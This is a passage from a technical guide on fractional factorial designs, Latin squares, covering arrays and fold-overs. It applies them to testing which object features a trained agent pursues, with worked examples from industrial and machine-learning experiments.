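The false position effect is gone because no main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction. The 40 points in the fifth row could still come from either colour × shape or position × count. A position × count effect would require an agent for which position and count make no difference on average but a large difference in combination, such as one drawn to a single object at the right-hand wall and to three at the left. That is possible, but most experimenters would think it less likely than an agent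 that wants red stars.

A goal with three requirements is harder to identify. Every tested cell has an even number of minus signs, so each cell other than ++++ lacks at least two of the trained features. An agent that requires a particular three of the four features will approach the object only in the trained cell, and so will an agent that requires all four. The four possible three-feature goals and the four-feature goal therefore give identical rates in all eight cells.

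### Five features in sixteen cells or eight

Let the fifth feature be size (E), with double size as the changed level. The full design has 32 cells. The generator E = ABCD halves it to 16, with I = ABCDE and resolution V:

| Effect | Alias | Effect | Alias | Effect | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BCDE | AB | CDE | BD | ACE |
| B | ACDE | AC | BDE | BE | ACD |
| C | ABDE | AD | BCE | CD | ABE |
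| D | ABCE | AE | BCD | CE | ABD |
| E | ABCD | BC | ADE | DE | ABC |

The design gives separate estimates of all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions, and these are correct if there are no interactions among three or more factors. An agent that pursues red stars only at the right-hand wall has such an interaction, ABC, and all seven effects of A, B and C are 20 points. ABC will appear as an interaction between count and size (last cell of the table), two features that the agent ignores.

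An eight-cell design for the same five features needs two generators, D = AB and E = AC. They give the words ABD and ACE, and multiplying these gives a third, BCDE. The defining relation is I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, so the resolution is only III and each effect has three aliases. The last column gives the estimates for the agent that pursues red stars anywhere, in any number and size:

| Effect | Two-way aliases | Longer aliases | Estimate |
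|---|---|---|---|
| A, colour | BD, CE | ABCDE | 40 |
| B, shape | AD | CDE, ABCE | 40 |
| C, position | AE | BDE, ABCD | 0 |
| D, count | AB | BCE, ACDE | 40 |
| E, size | AC | BCD, ABDE | 0 |
| BC | DE | ACD, ABE | 0 |
| BE | CD | ABC, ADE | 0 |

Count now shows the false effect because the experimenter assigned it the column for colour × shape. Choosing the generators D = AC and E = BC instead avoids this. The defining relation is then I = ACD = BCE = ABDE, and colour × shape is aliased with count × size rather than with a main effect. The estimates for this agent are 40 for colour, 40 for shape, 40 for their interaction, and 0 for everything else. NIST recommends this approach when an experimenter suspects beforehand that one or two particular features interact. It protects only the suspected interactions, so an agent that pursued red objects at the right-hand wall would now produce a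 false effect of count.

### Choosing a design for up to seven features

The next table gives standard designs and one set of generators for each. The last column counts the two-way interactions that are aliased neither with a main effect nor with another two-way interaction. An experimenter can estimate these by assuming only that three-way and higher interactions are negligible.

| Features | Full design | Cells tested | Generators | Resolution | Separate two-way interactions |
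|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | C = AB | III | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | D = ABC | IV | 0 of 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | E = ABCD | V | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | D = AB, E = AC | III | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | F = ABCDE | VI | 15 of 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | E = ABC, F = BCD | IV | 0 of 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | D = AB, E = AC, F = BC | III | 0 of 15 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | G = ABCDEF | VII | 21 of 21 |
| 7 | 128 | 32 | F = ABCD, G = ABDE | IV | 15 of 21 |
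| 7 | 128 | 16 | E = ABC, F = BCD, G = ACD | IV | 0 of 21 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | D = AB, E = AC, F = BC, G = ABC | III | 0 of 21 |

The sizes and resolutions follow NIST's summary of useful designs. The generators for six features in 16 cells also appear in the example output of NCSS's software manual *Fractional Factorial Designs*. MathWorks' manual of the same name describes a design like the one in the last row. That design tests seven features in a sixteenth of the cells but confounds main effects with two-way interactions.

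The last column matters most to anyone interested in conjunctive goals. With three or four features, no fraction in the table can estimate any two-way interaction separately. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* likewise says that fractions are not much use for fewer than five factors. With five features, half the cells are enough to estimate every two-way interaction.

Two designs with the same resolution can have different numbers of short words, so resolution alone isn't enough to choose between them. For eight features in 32 cells, NIST compares two designs of resolution IV. One has three four-letter words and keeps 13 of the 28 two-way interactions separate from all the others. The other has five four-letter words and keeps four separate. (NIST lists a fifth, between features 2 and 7, but the defining relation it gives makes this an alias of the interaction between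 4 and 6.) A design has *minimum aberration* if it has the highest possible resolution for its size and, among designs with that resolution, the fewest short words.

### Partial aliasing in Plackett–Burman designs

The designs so far have 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cells. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published two-level designs in which the number of cells is another multiple of four, such as 12, 20 or 24. Their 12-cell design handles up to 11 features. Each of the four combinations of any two features appears in exactly three cells, so main effects are never aliased with each other.

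These designs have no defining relation. In the fractions above, the columns for any two effects are either identical (up to sign) or uncorrelated. In the 12-cell design, the column for a two-way interaction is partly correlated with the main-effect column of each feature outside that interaction, which is called *partial aliasing*. In NIST's version, for instance, the product of the first two columns has the same sign as the third column in eight rows and the opposite sign in four. The correlation is (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3, so the estimate for the third feature includes a third of the interaction between the first two.

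Suppose colour and shape take the first two columns, nine other features take the rest, and the agent pursues only red stars. Three of the 12 cells contain red stars, so colour and shape each get the correct estimate of 40. The colour × shape interaction of 40 adds 13.3 points to the estimates for six of the other features and subtracts 13.3 from the remaining three. With 100 episodes per cell, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so all nine false effects would look statistically significant.

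Spreading the interaction out like this helps somewhat, because two estimates of 40 alongside nine of exactly a third that size are a recognizable sign of a single interaction. The four-cell fraction gave no such sign. But the pattern disappears when there are several interactions, because their contributions add up or cancel. If the agent pursues red stars only at the right-hand wall, and position takes the third column, only two of the 12 cells meet all three conditions. Colour, shape and position each get an estimate of 26.7 points, but so do the features in columns 7 and 10, which the agent ignores. The other six features get zero. The results look like those of an agent that responds equally to five features.

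NIST recommends Plackett–Burman designs for finding large main effects when all interactions are negligible by comparison. A feature with a large estimate in such a test is worth examining further, but the estimate doesn't show that the agent responds to that feature.

### The assumptions behind a fraction

When two effects are aliased, an experimenter who attributes the estimate to one of them is relying on assumptions about which effects are likely. Three are standard:

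- *Sparsity*: only a few of the possible effects are large.
- *Hierarchy*: main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way interactions.
- *Heredity*: features rarely interact unless at least one of them also has a main effect.

These assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the same data. In the 16-cell design for five features, the agent that pursues red stars at the right-hand wall produced an estimate of 20 points for DE, which is aliased with ABC. Hierarchy favours DE, because it involves fewer features. Heredity favours ABC, the correct answer, because colour, shape and position all have main effects while count and size have none. In the four-cell design, hierarchy leads to the false position effect, because it favours C over AB. Heredity can't correct the mistake, because all three main effects look equally large.

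Heredity has also worked well on real data. Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Design and Analysis of Experiments* describes a chemical process with four factors: temperature (A), pressure (B), formaldehyde concentration (C) and stirring rate (D). Eight of the 16 combinations, with D = ABC, give main effects on the filtration rate of 19 for A, 1.5 for B, 14 for C and 16.5 for D. The three pairs of aliased interactions have estimates of −1 for AB + CD, −18.5 for AC + BD and 19 for AD + BC. Pressure has almost no main effect, so under heredity the two large estimates are more likely to come from AC and AD than from BD and BC. The full set of 16 combinations confirms this. Hierarchy fits less well, since these two interactions are about as large as the biggest main effect.

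Single examples can't show how often the assumptions hold. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) used a meta-analysis of 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure regularities among main effects and interactions. Such regularities help in planning an experiment, but even rare interactions can distort the main effects estimated from a small fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that each two-way interaction independently has a 10% chance of being large. In the eight-cell design for five features, six two-way interactions are aliased with main effects, and the chance that at least one is large is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. In the eight-cell design for seven features, all 21 are aliased with main effects, and the chance is 89%.

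### Agents trained on one exact combination

The next table compares two of NIST's examples with three constructed agents, to check whether regularities from published experiments apply to an agent whose training rewarded a single combination of features. The effects in the NIST examples were calculated from NIST's published measurements.

| Case | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interaction |
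|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, uniformity of a product | 2.75, 2.5, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NIST, measurements used for the half fraction | 8.5, 1.5, 6.5 | −3.5, −14.5, 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Agent pursues red objects | 80, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Agent pursues red stars | 40, 40, 0 | 40, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Agent pursues red stars at the right-hand wall | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 |

In the first row, pressure, table speed and down force each change the product's uniformity, and the interactions are small, as an engineer would hope. An agent that has settled on one feature is an even easier case. But hierarchy fails for an agent with a conjunctive goal. If the goal requires k features, and the agent reaches the object in 90% of episodes when all k are present and 10% otherwise, then each of the 2ᵏ − 1 effects among those features, from the main effects up to the k-way interaction, is 80/2ᵏ⁻¹ points. Sparsity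 also fails as k grows, since a goal with five requirements has 31 equal effects of 5 points. Heredity still holds, but it doesn't help choose between interactions, because every feature involved has a main effect.

There are also reasons to expect agents to differ from industrial processes. In one of NIST's examples, the speed of a polishing machine varies between 16 and 24 revolutions per minute, and the yield changes smoothly over that range. There is no such range between a star and a disc, and a network that learned to recognize one particular object may hardly respond to an object with only half of its features. But training on a single combination doesn't force an agent to learn a conjunctive goal, and Brown and Young's results are compatible with both weak and strong interactions. Some form of sparsity is also plausible, since an agent may ignore most of the features on a long list.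 An experimenter therefore can't safely assume either that hierarchy holds for an untested agent or that it fails.

An experimenter can at least work out in advance which conjunctive goals a fraction would fail to distinguish. With five features (colour, shape, position, count and size), there are 26 possible goals that require two or more of them. In the eight-cell design with D = AB and E = AC, 14 of these goals lead the agent to approach the object only in the trained cell, so all 14 give the same eight rates. In the 16-cell design with E = ABCD, only six goals have this problem, namely the five with four requirements and the one with five. The full design distinguishes all 26.

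These counts assume that the fraction includes the trained cell. The signs of the two generators divide the 32 cells into four quarters, and only one quarter contains the trained cell, all-plus. In the other three, an agent that pursues the exact training object would score 10% everywhere. Every estimated effect would be zero, and the experimenter might conclude that the agent pursues nothing.

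## Latin squares for features with three or more levels

Testing several changed colours protects against choosing one that is unrepresentative, but it makes the full crossing much larger. Three colours, three shapes and three positions give 27 cells, and four of each give 64. A *Latin square* tests three features with n levels each in only n² cells, chosen so that each level of one feature appears exactly once with each level of every other feature. It is a fractional design, so its conclusions depend on assumptions about interactions between features. All the examples with agents in this section are hypothetical.

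### Nine cells instead of 27

Number the levels of each feature 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for the level seen in training. The colours are red, blue and green, the shapes are star, disc and cross, and the positions are the right-hand wall, the left-hand wall and the middle of the floor. The experimenter tests each of the nine combinations of colour and shape once and sets the position by the rule

position = colour + shape (mod 3)

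where "mod 3" means subtracting 3 from any sum of 3 or more:

| | Star (0) | Disc (1) | Cross (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red (0)** | right (0) | left (1) | middle (2) |
| **Blue (1)** | left (1) | middle (2) | right (0) |
| **Green (2)** | middle (2) | right (0) | left (1) |

Each position occurs once in every row and once in every column. If the features don't interact, the experimenter can compare the three positions fairly by averaging the approach rates in each position's cells, because each average covers every colour and every shape once. The experimenter can compare colours and shapes in the same way.

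A Latin square leaves few degrees of freedom for checking whether the features interact. Degrees of freedom are the numbers the data can determine, and nine approach rates can determine nine. The average uses one and the main effect of each of the three features uses two, which leaves two. With n levels per feature, the number left is n² − 1 − 3(n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2).

| Levels per feature | Cells in full crossing | Cells in square | Numbers for main effects | Left over |
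|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 12 | 12 |

The first row is the four-cell fraction of colour, shape and position from the previous section. With three levels, the interaction of colour and shape alone takes four numbers to describe. In the Latin square, two of these are aliased with the main effect of position, and the other two are left over. With four levels, the interaction takes nine numbers, of which three are aliased with position and six are left over.

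The leftover degrees of freedom can therefore show that some interaction exists, but not which one. In *One Factor Randomised Block Latin Square Variant*, Doncaster and Davey analyse a 3×3 square with four observations per cell and find a significant interaction in the two leftover degrees of freedom (P = 0.020). They comment that two-way interactions cannot be separated unless one factor has negligible interactions with both of the others.

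### A false preference for a position

Suppose the agent pursues only red stars, wherever they are, and approaches them in 90% of episodes and everything else in 10%. The cells at the right-hand wall contain a red star, a blue cross and a green disc, so the average there is (90 + 10 + 10)/3 = 36.7%. The left-hand wall and the middle of the floor both average 10%. The agent therefore seems to prefer the trained position, although position makes no difference to it. The averages for colour and shape are the same as those for position, with 36.7% for the trained level and 10% for each of the others, so the averages can't show that position is the feature with no effect.

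An agent that pursues anything red or star-shaped produces the opposite error. It averages 36.7% at the right-hand wall and 63.3% at each of the other positions, so it seems to avoid the wall where it was trained. More levels reduce these errors but don't remove them. In a 4×4 square, the agent that pursues red stars averages 30% at the trained position and 10% elsewhere.

To use the two leftover degrees of freedom, the experimenter compares the nine rates with those that the main effects alone would predict:

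| Cells | Observed (%) | Predicted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red star, right | 90 | 72.2 | 17.8 |
| The six cells with exactly one trained level | 10 | 18.9 | −8.9 |
| Blue disc, middle; green cross, left | 10 | −7.8 | 17.8 |

With 100 episodes per cell, the standard error of each rate is 3 percentage points, so differences this large can't be chance. But the standard analysis of a Latin square treats any variation that the three features don't explain as random error. It divides the variation due to each feature by this unexplained variation, both per degree of freedom, and here the ratio is exactly 1 for colour, shape and position. An experimenter who entered only the nine averages would conclude that none of the three features matters. Measuring error by the variation between episodes instead makes all three look highly significant, including position.

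The online tutorial *Latin Square Designs* recommends either defending the no-interaction assumption from context or checking it with the statistician John Tukey's one-degree-of-freedom test, which measures whether the differences vary with the square of each predicted rate's distance from the overall average. In this example that square accounts for all of the differences, so the test would detect the interaction if the experimenter estimated the error from the episodes. It couldn't identify which features are involved, because agents that pursue red objects at the right-hand wall, stars at the right-hand wall, or red stars only at the right-hand wall all produce the same nine rates as this agent.

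### Shifting the square

The experimenter can separate these agents by running a second square in which every position moves on by one, so that position = colour + shape + 1 (mod 3). The red star is now at the left-hand wall, and the false preference moves there with it. A third square, with + 2 in the rule, moves it to the middle of the floor. These are the average approach rates by position, in per cent:

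| Square | Right | Left | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour + shape | 36.7 | 10 | 10 |
| colour + shape + 1 | 10 | 36.7 | 10 |
| colour + shape + 2 | 10 | 10 | 36.7 |
| All 27 cells | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The three squares share no cells and together make up the full crossing, which correctly shows that position has no effect. Two squares are enough to show that the position the agent appears to prefer changes from one square to another. By contrast, an agent that heads for the right-hand wall regardless of what is there would favour the same position in both.

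Shifting also distinguishes the other agents. The next table gives the one cell in each square that leads each agent to approach in 90% of episodes:

| What the agent pursues | First square | Second square | Third square | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stars | red star, right | red star, left | red star, middle | position |
| Red objects at the right-hand wall | red star, right | red cross, right | red disc, right | shape |
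| Stars at the right-hand wall | red star, right | green star, right | blue star, right | colour |
| Red stars at the right-hand wall | red star, right | none | none | no approach after the first |

If an agent's goal combines two of the three features, the level it seems to prefer in the third feature changes from one square to another. As with two-level fractions, the first square should include the trained cell, or the last agent in the table will seem to pursue nothing.

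Doncaster and Davey provide teaching data for three factors in all 27 combinations, arranged as three such squares. They analyse the whole set together, but averaging the response by the level of factor C within each square shows the same movement:

| Square | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Second | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Third | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| All 27 combinations | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

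Anyone who ran only the first square would choose C3 as the best level of C. They would choose C1 if they ran only the second square, and C2 if they ran only the third. Over all 27 combinations, C has no significant effect (P = 0.41), while the interaction of A and B is very large. The response is high for only two of the nine combinations of A and B, and within each square, both of these appear with the same level of C.

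Textbooks often recommend choosing a square at random. There are 12 possible 3×3 squares, and Doncaster and Davey give counts of 576 for 4×4 squares and 161,280 for 5×5 squares. Over many random choices, the false preference would fall equally often on each position and cancel out. But an experimenter who runs only one square still gets that square's false preference, so choosing at random does not replace running a second square.

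The three squares are also a convenient way to divide a full crossing into sessions. In an example by Maghsoodloo, an experimenter studies how three three-level factors affect the density of ceramic tiles but can complete only nine runs a day. Running one suitably chosen set of nine each day makes differences between days indistinguishable from part of the three-way interaction, but leaves the main effects and two-way interactions unaffected. That part of the three-way interaction matters in a test of an agent's goals. If an agent pursues red stars only at the right-hand wall, and that combination comes up on the first day, the agent will approach an object that day and never again, which might look like a fault in the later sessions.

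### Goal features and nuisance conditions

So far the square has held three features that might each be part of the agent's goal. Most textbook squares have a different purpose. The NIST handbook's page *Latin square and related designs* describes a square with one factor of interest and two nuisance factors, which may affect the result but aren't what the experiment is meant to study. The square balances the nuisance factors so that they don't distort the comparison.

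Montana State University's *Latin Square Designs* gives a typical example, in which a biologist grows four varieties of peanut on a plot divided into four rows and four columns, with each variety once in each row and column. Yields differ far more between columns than between varieties. If the analysis ignored rows and columns, their differences would count as error, and the error variance would be about 23. Accounting for rows and columns reduces it to 4.0, though the evidence for a difference between varieties is still modest (P = 0.087).

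For an agent, the feature of interest might be colour, and the nuisance conditions might be the starting place and the session in which the test takes place:

| Starting place | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | red | blue | green |
| Upper wall | blue | green | red |
| Lower wall | green | red | blue |

According to the same handbook page, the model assumes no interactions between the two nuisance factors, or between either of them and the factor of interest. Different violations of this assumption distort the results in different ways. Suppose the agent pursues red objects but can't see the test object from the lower wall. Its rate for red is then 10% from the lower wall and 90% from the other two starting places, an average of 63.3%, compared with 10% for blue and green. These are the correct averages over the three starting places, though 63.3%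 doesn't describe the agent's behaviour from any of them. However, the interaction creates a false difference between sessions, because session 2, which pairs red with the lower wall, averages 10%, while the other two average 36.7%.

This false effect does little harm because the experimenter isn't trying to learn about sessions. The colour averages become wrong only if the two nuisance conditions interact with each other (for example, if starting at the lower wall is a handicap only in the third session) or if all three factors interact. The square is therefore safer for balancing nuisances than for studying three goal features, where the experimenter interprets all three main effects and an interaction between any two features can distort the estimated main effect of the third. It isn't safe for testing whether a colour preference depends on the starting place, which requires crossing the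 two.

Test order needs extra care if the agent learns or remembers anything between episodes. Doncaster and Davey mention crossover trials, in which each subject receives every treatment, and the subject and the order of treatment are the nuisance factors. If the rows of the square above are three copies of the agent instead of starting places, blue always comes straight after red unless it comes first. Any after-effect of red then becomes part of the result for blue. Adding three more copies with the orders red–green–blue, green–blue–red and blue–red–green fixes this, because each colour then follows each of the others equally often.

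Order can't affect a simulated agent with fixed weights and no memory between episodes, and a program can draw a new starting place for every episode with no extra work. A Latin square is more useful with a physical robot, where somebody has to move the objects by hand.

The history of market research suggests that careless use can discredit the Latin square. In *The rise and fall of the Latin Square in marketing*, Hamlin (2005) reports that researchers adopted the design in 1953 and that it was popular until 1973, when it abruptly disappeared from the field's publications. He attributes this to increasingly poor application and to a mistaken belief that full and fractional factorials were superior. He argues that the square is still unmatched for some purposes, which may be true for balancing nuisance variables. For goal features, however, the full factorial is superior because it can estimate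 the interactions that bias the square's estimates.

### Four or more features

A *Graeco-Latin square* adds a fourth feature without adding any cells. It consists of two Latin squares laid over each other so that every pair of their entries occurs once. In this example the fourth feature is size, with the trained size as level 0, double size as 1 and half size as 2, and the rule is size = colour + 2 × shape (mod 3):

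| | Star | Disc | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | right, trained size | left, half | middle, double |
| **Blue** | left, double | middle, trained size | right, half |
| **Green** | middle, half | right, double | left, trained size |

The full crossing has 81 cells. Estimating the average and the four main effects uses all nine degrees of freedom, leaving none to check the fit. For the agent that pursues red stars, the approach rate now averages 36.7% at each feature's trained level and 10% at its other levels. The main effects predict all nine observed rates exactly, even though they wrongly imply that all four features matter equally. Only the untested cells would reveal the error. For example, the main effects predict an impossible approach rate of −16.7% for a blue disc of double size at the left-hand wall. All 11 possible goals that require two or more of the four trained levels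 produce these same nine rates.

Graeco-Latin squares exist for every number of levels except two and six. Leonhard Euler conjectured that there were none for 6, 10, 14 and so on. Gaston Tarry confirmed the case of six in 1901, but around 1960 Bose, Shrikhande and Parker showed that they exist for all the larger sizes in Euler's list. An experimenter with six colours, six shapes and six positions can therefore use a Latin square but can't add a fourth feature with six levels in the same 36 cells.

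Squares of some sizes can fit still more features. NIST's *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs* gives a design for five four-level factors that takes 16 runs instead of the full crossing's 1,024. It notes that no such design exists for three-level factors. The four-level design's main effects again use every degree of freedom.

All these squares are examples of *orthogonal arrays*. In an array of strength 2, every pair of levels of any two features occurs equally often. In an array of strength 3, the same is true of every combination of levels of any three features. The difference matters for conjunctive goals. Four three-level features fit into a strength-3 array of 27 cells with the rule size = colour + shape + position (mod 3). The next table shows how far the average at the trained level exceeds the average at the changed levels, in percentage points, for the agent that pursues red stars:

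| Design | Cells | Colour | Shape | Position | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graeco-Latin square | 9 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Strength-3 array | 27 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Full crossing | 81 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |

The 27-cell array removes the false effects because red stars now occur once at each position and once in each size. But like the two-level resolution IV design, it can't distinguish a goal with three requirements from one with all four.

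Features don't all need the same number of levels. If the room has only two usable positions, the experimenter can put the object at the right-hand wall wherever the nine-cell square specifies the middle of the floor. Every colour and every shape then occurs twice at the right and once at the left, so comparisons between colours and between shapes remain fair.

### Covering arrays

A *covering array* has the weaker requirement that, for any two features, every pair of levels occurs at least once. Software engineers use such arrays to look for faults that appear only when two particular settings occur together. For ten two-level features, the full crossing has 1,024 cells, but six are enough for a covering array. In the first cell, every feature is as in training. Each feature is then changed in a different set of three of the other five cells, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two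 sets share at least one cell, which supplies the pair −−, and each includes a cell that the other lacks, which supplies +− and −+. The first cell supplies ++.

Suppose the agent gets stuck whenever a double-sized object is at the left-hand wall. At least one of the six cells has both levels, so the agent will get stuck during the test. The test won't identify the cause, because a single cell with ten features contains 45 pairs of levels, and any of them could be the cause.

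A covering array can't estimate effects, even for an agent whose goal involves no interaction. If the agent pursues red objects, comparing averages in the six cells correctly gives colour an effect of 80 points. But it also wrongly gives six of the other features an effect of 26.7 points and the remaining three −26.7, because their levels don't occur equally often with red and with the changed colour. No analysis can correct this without further assumptions, because six rates can't determine an average and ten main effects. Testing six cells is still a quick way to look for invisible objects and lost skills before a larger test.

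## When a fraction is worth using, and how to separate what it mixes

The precision of an effect depends on the total number of episodes, not on how many cells share them. Testing half of the cells therefore doesn't halve the number of episodes needed for a given precision. If the number of episodes is the only constraint, the full design is just as precise as the half, and it has no aliases.

### Precision with a fixed number of episodes

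Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, examines this equality when units (such as randomly generated rooms, each assigned to one cell) respond differently to the same change. Halving the number of cells doubles the episodes in each, which halves the variance of each cell's rate. But each rate also has twice the weight in the estimate, which quadruples its contribution to the variance. Each cell therefore contributes twice as much variance, but there are half as many cells, so the total stays the same.

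A fraction can still have a smaller variance than the full design in two situations. The first is when the aliased effects differ from unit to unit. The fraction's variance, averaged over all fractions with the same aliases, is then smaller than the full design's by the variance of those effects across units, divided by N. In one of Chen's simulations, with 400 units and three factors, an aliased interaction averaged zero but varied widely between units. The fraction's variance was half the full design's (4.01 against 8.01, both multiplied by N). However, the usual variance estimate was about 9 for both designs, so an experimenter could not have detected the gain or reported a narrower interval.

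The second case is when one fraction contains the less variable cells. In another simulation, the two halves had variances of 7.86 and 1.44, against 4.65 for the full design. An experimenter has to know beforehand which half has the lower variance to benefit from this. Choosing a half gives no such gain for the agent that pursues red stars, because rates of 10% and 90% have the same variance.

The harm from aliasing can far outweigh either gain. When Chen set the true main effect to 1 and the aliased interaction to 0.5, the two halves gave average estimates of 1.50 and 0.50. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in less than 1% of repetitions, compared with 97% for the full design.

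With many features, a full design may have more cells than the experimenter has episodes. If the agent is simulated, another solution is to set each feature's level by a coin flip in every episode. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proves that even odds for each factor are close to optimal for a single round of testing, provided there are no interactions above a chosen order. Random choice also avoids exact aliases. With 1,000 episodes, the columns of two different effects typically have a correlation of about 0.03, so omitting a 40-point interaction from the analysis shifts another estimate by about 1.3 points, compared with the full 40 in a badly chosen fraction.

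### When each cell has its own cost

A fraction saves money or time when setting up a cell is expensive. Suppose a test with a physical robot takes 800 episodes of one minute each:

| Setup time per cell | 16 cells | 8 cells | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 hours | 13.3 hours | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 18.7 hours | 16.0 hours | 14% |
| 5 hours | 93.3 hours | 53.3 hours | 43% |

A fraction also reduces the work of making new objects, but only when the features belong to the objects themselves. The eight-cell test of colour, shape, position and count needs red stars, red discs, blue stars and blue discs, just as the full test does. If the four features were colour, shape, size and surface texture, the full design would need 16 different objects and the fraction eight.

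A fraction saves the most when every cell needs its own training run, which happens when the experimenter varies the training conditions rather than the test scene. Gatti, Embrechts and Linton (2013), in *An empirical analysis of reinforcement learning using design of experiments*, crossed three settings of a learning algorithm in 135 combinations and trained ten networks per combination on a simple driving task, for a total of 1,350 runs. Each agent in the original maze game took 40 hours to train, so training ten agents in each of 16 cells would take 6,400 hours, and a half fraction would save 3,200 of them.

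However, failed runs do more damage to a fraction than to a full design. Fewer than half of Gatti and colleagues' runs (656) passed their tests of successful learning, and some combinations never produced a working network. If a fraction uses eight cells to estimate eight quantities, losing even one cell leaves some of those quantities undetermined.

### Two fractions from AI research in 2026

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model: a gate on the attention output (G), an optimizer called Muon (M), extra normalization (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid of two layer types (H). Each combination needed training on about 300 million tokens. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations, using the resolution V design for five features (defining relation I = GMSEH), and repeated each with a second random seed.

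The experts lowered the model's prediction error most, by an average of 0.098 nats per token, followed by Muon (0.051), the hybrid (0.037) and normalization (0.019). The gate made almost no difference on average. The largest interaction estimates were about 0.012, and each combines a two-way interaction with the three-way interaction of the other three changes. The estimate for G × M, for example, is also the estimate for S × E × H. As Sengupta points out, repeating the runs with a second seed doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the repeats cover the same 16 combinations.

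The repeated runs were valuable for measuring noise, because 16 single runs are just enough to calculate 16 estimates and leave no data for calculating run-to-run variation. A standard workaround assumes that most effects are near zero and treats their typical size as noise. Here it gave a standard deviation of 0.020 nats, about six times the 0.0036 that Sengupta found from repeated runs. The workaround would be just as unreliable for training runs that produce agents with conjunctive goals, because such goals create many effects of equal size.

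One result from outside the fraction can be used to check the assumption that higher interactions are negligible. Under that assumption, the first seed's main effects and two-way interactions imply that adding the gate to a model without any of the changes should raise its error by 0.0007. Sengupta reports that it lowered the error by 0.019. If 0.0036 is the right measure of noise, the gap between these figures is about four standard errors. The gap equals a signed sum of all 16 interactions among three or more changes, so each interaction could be small, but their signed sum doesn't appear to be zero.

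In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller fraction. They gave a coding agent up to four aids for writing the input files of a geology simulator: document retrieval (R), a check that stops it from finishing with an invalid file (S), the same check as an optional tool (X), and a memory sheet (M). They tested eight of the 16 combinations, with I = RSXM, and scored the files from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference. On 17 validation tasks, retrieval lowered the score by 0.037, and the other main effects were no larger than 0.011.

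They chose a factorial design to detect aids that help only in combination, and gave retrieval and the finishing check as an example. But their fraction can't identify that interaction, R × S, because it is aliased with X × M. R × X is also aliased with S × M, and R × M with S × X. The estimate from their published scores is −0.010 for R × S and X × M together, with a standard error of about 0.009.

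Ho and colleagues also tested S, X and M together, a cell outside the fraction. R × S and X × M have opposite signs there, so attributing the −0.010 to one or the other changes the predicted score by 0.010. But the standard error of that cell's average is also about 0.010. A cell chosen to separate two effects needs enough repetitions to detect the difference between the two predicted scores.

### Finishing the four-feature test

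The eight-cell test of colour (A), shape (B), position (C) and count (D), with D = ABC, gave estimates of 40 points for colour, 40 for shape, and another 40 that could come from either colour × shape or position × count.

The standard remedy is a *fold-over*, a second batch of cells that repeats the first with the signs of some or all features reversed. Reversing a feature changes the sign of every word in the defining relation that contains its letter. If a word contains two reversed letters, the changes cancel, so a fold-over removes only the words with an odd number of reversed letters.

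Reversing all four features therefore repeats the same eight cells and separates none of the mixed effects. The only word is ABCD, so the four sign changes cancel. For example, ++++ becomes −−−− and ++−− becomes −−++, which are both already in the first batch. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, a page of software documentation, warns against reversing every factor in a resolution IV design for this reason and recommends reversing a single factor.

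Reversing count alone changes the rule to D = −ABC, which gives the eight missing cells. The second batch estimates AB − CD where the first estimated AB + CD. For the agent that pursues red stars, both estimates are 40, so

AB = (40 + 40) / 2 = 40 and CD = (40 − 40) / 2 = 0

The 16 cells together make up the full design, and every effect is separate.

Half of the new cells can be enough. In a *partial fold-over*, the experimenter runs only the new cells in which some other feature has a fixed level. With colour held at +, these are the four scenes, with the approach rates that each explanation predicts:

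| Cell | Scene | If colour × shape is 40 | If position × count is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +++− | three red stars, right | 90 | 50 |
| ++−+ | one red star, left | 90 | 50 |
| +−++ | one red disc, right | 10 | 50 |
| +−−− | three red discs, left | 10 | 50 |

In these cells cd always equals −b, so the difference between stars and discs estimates B + AB − CD. That difference is 80, and the first batch gave B = 40, so AB − CD = 40. Combined with AB + CD = 40, this again gives 40 for colour × shape and 0 for position × count. With 100 episodes per cell, the standard error of the colour × shape estimate is 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 if the experimenter completes the full design.

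The earlier check for impossible rates also rules out the position × count explanation here, because that explanation predicts a rate of −30% for three blue discs at the right-hand wall. With smaller effects, the experimenter would need the extra cells.

Holding colour at − would also separate the two effects. But the agent would then ignore all four objects, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the agent was uninterested in blue or unable to see it.

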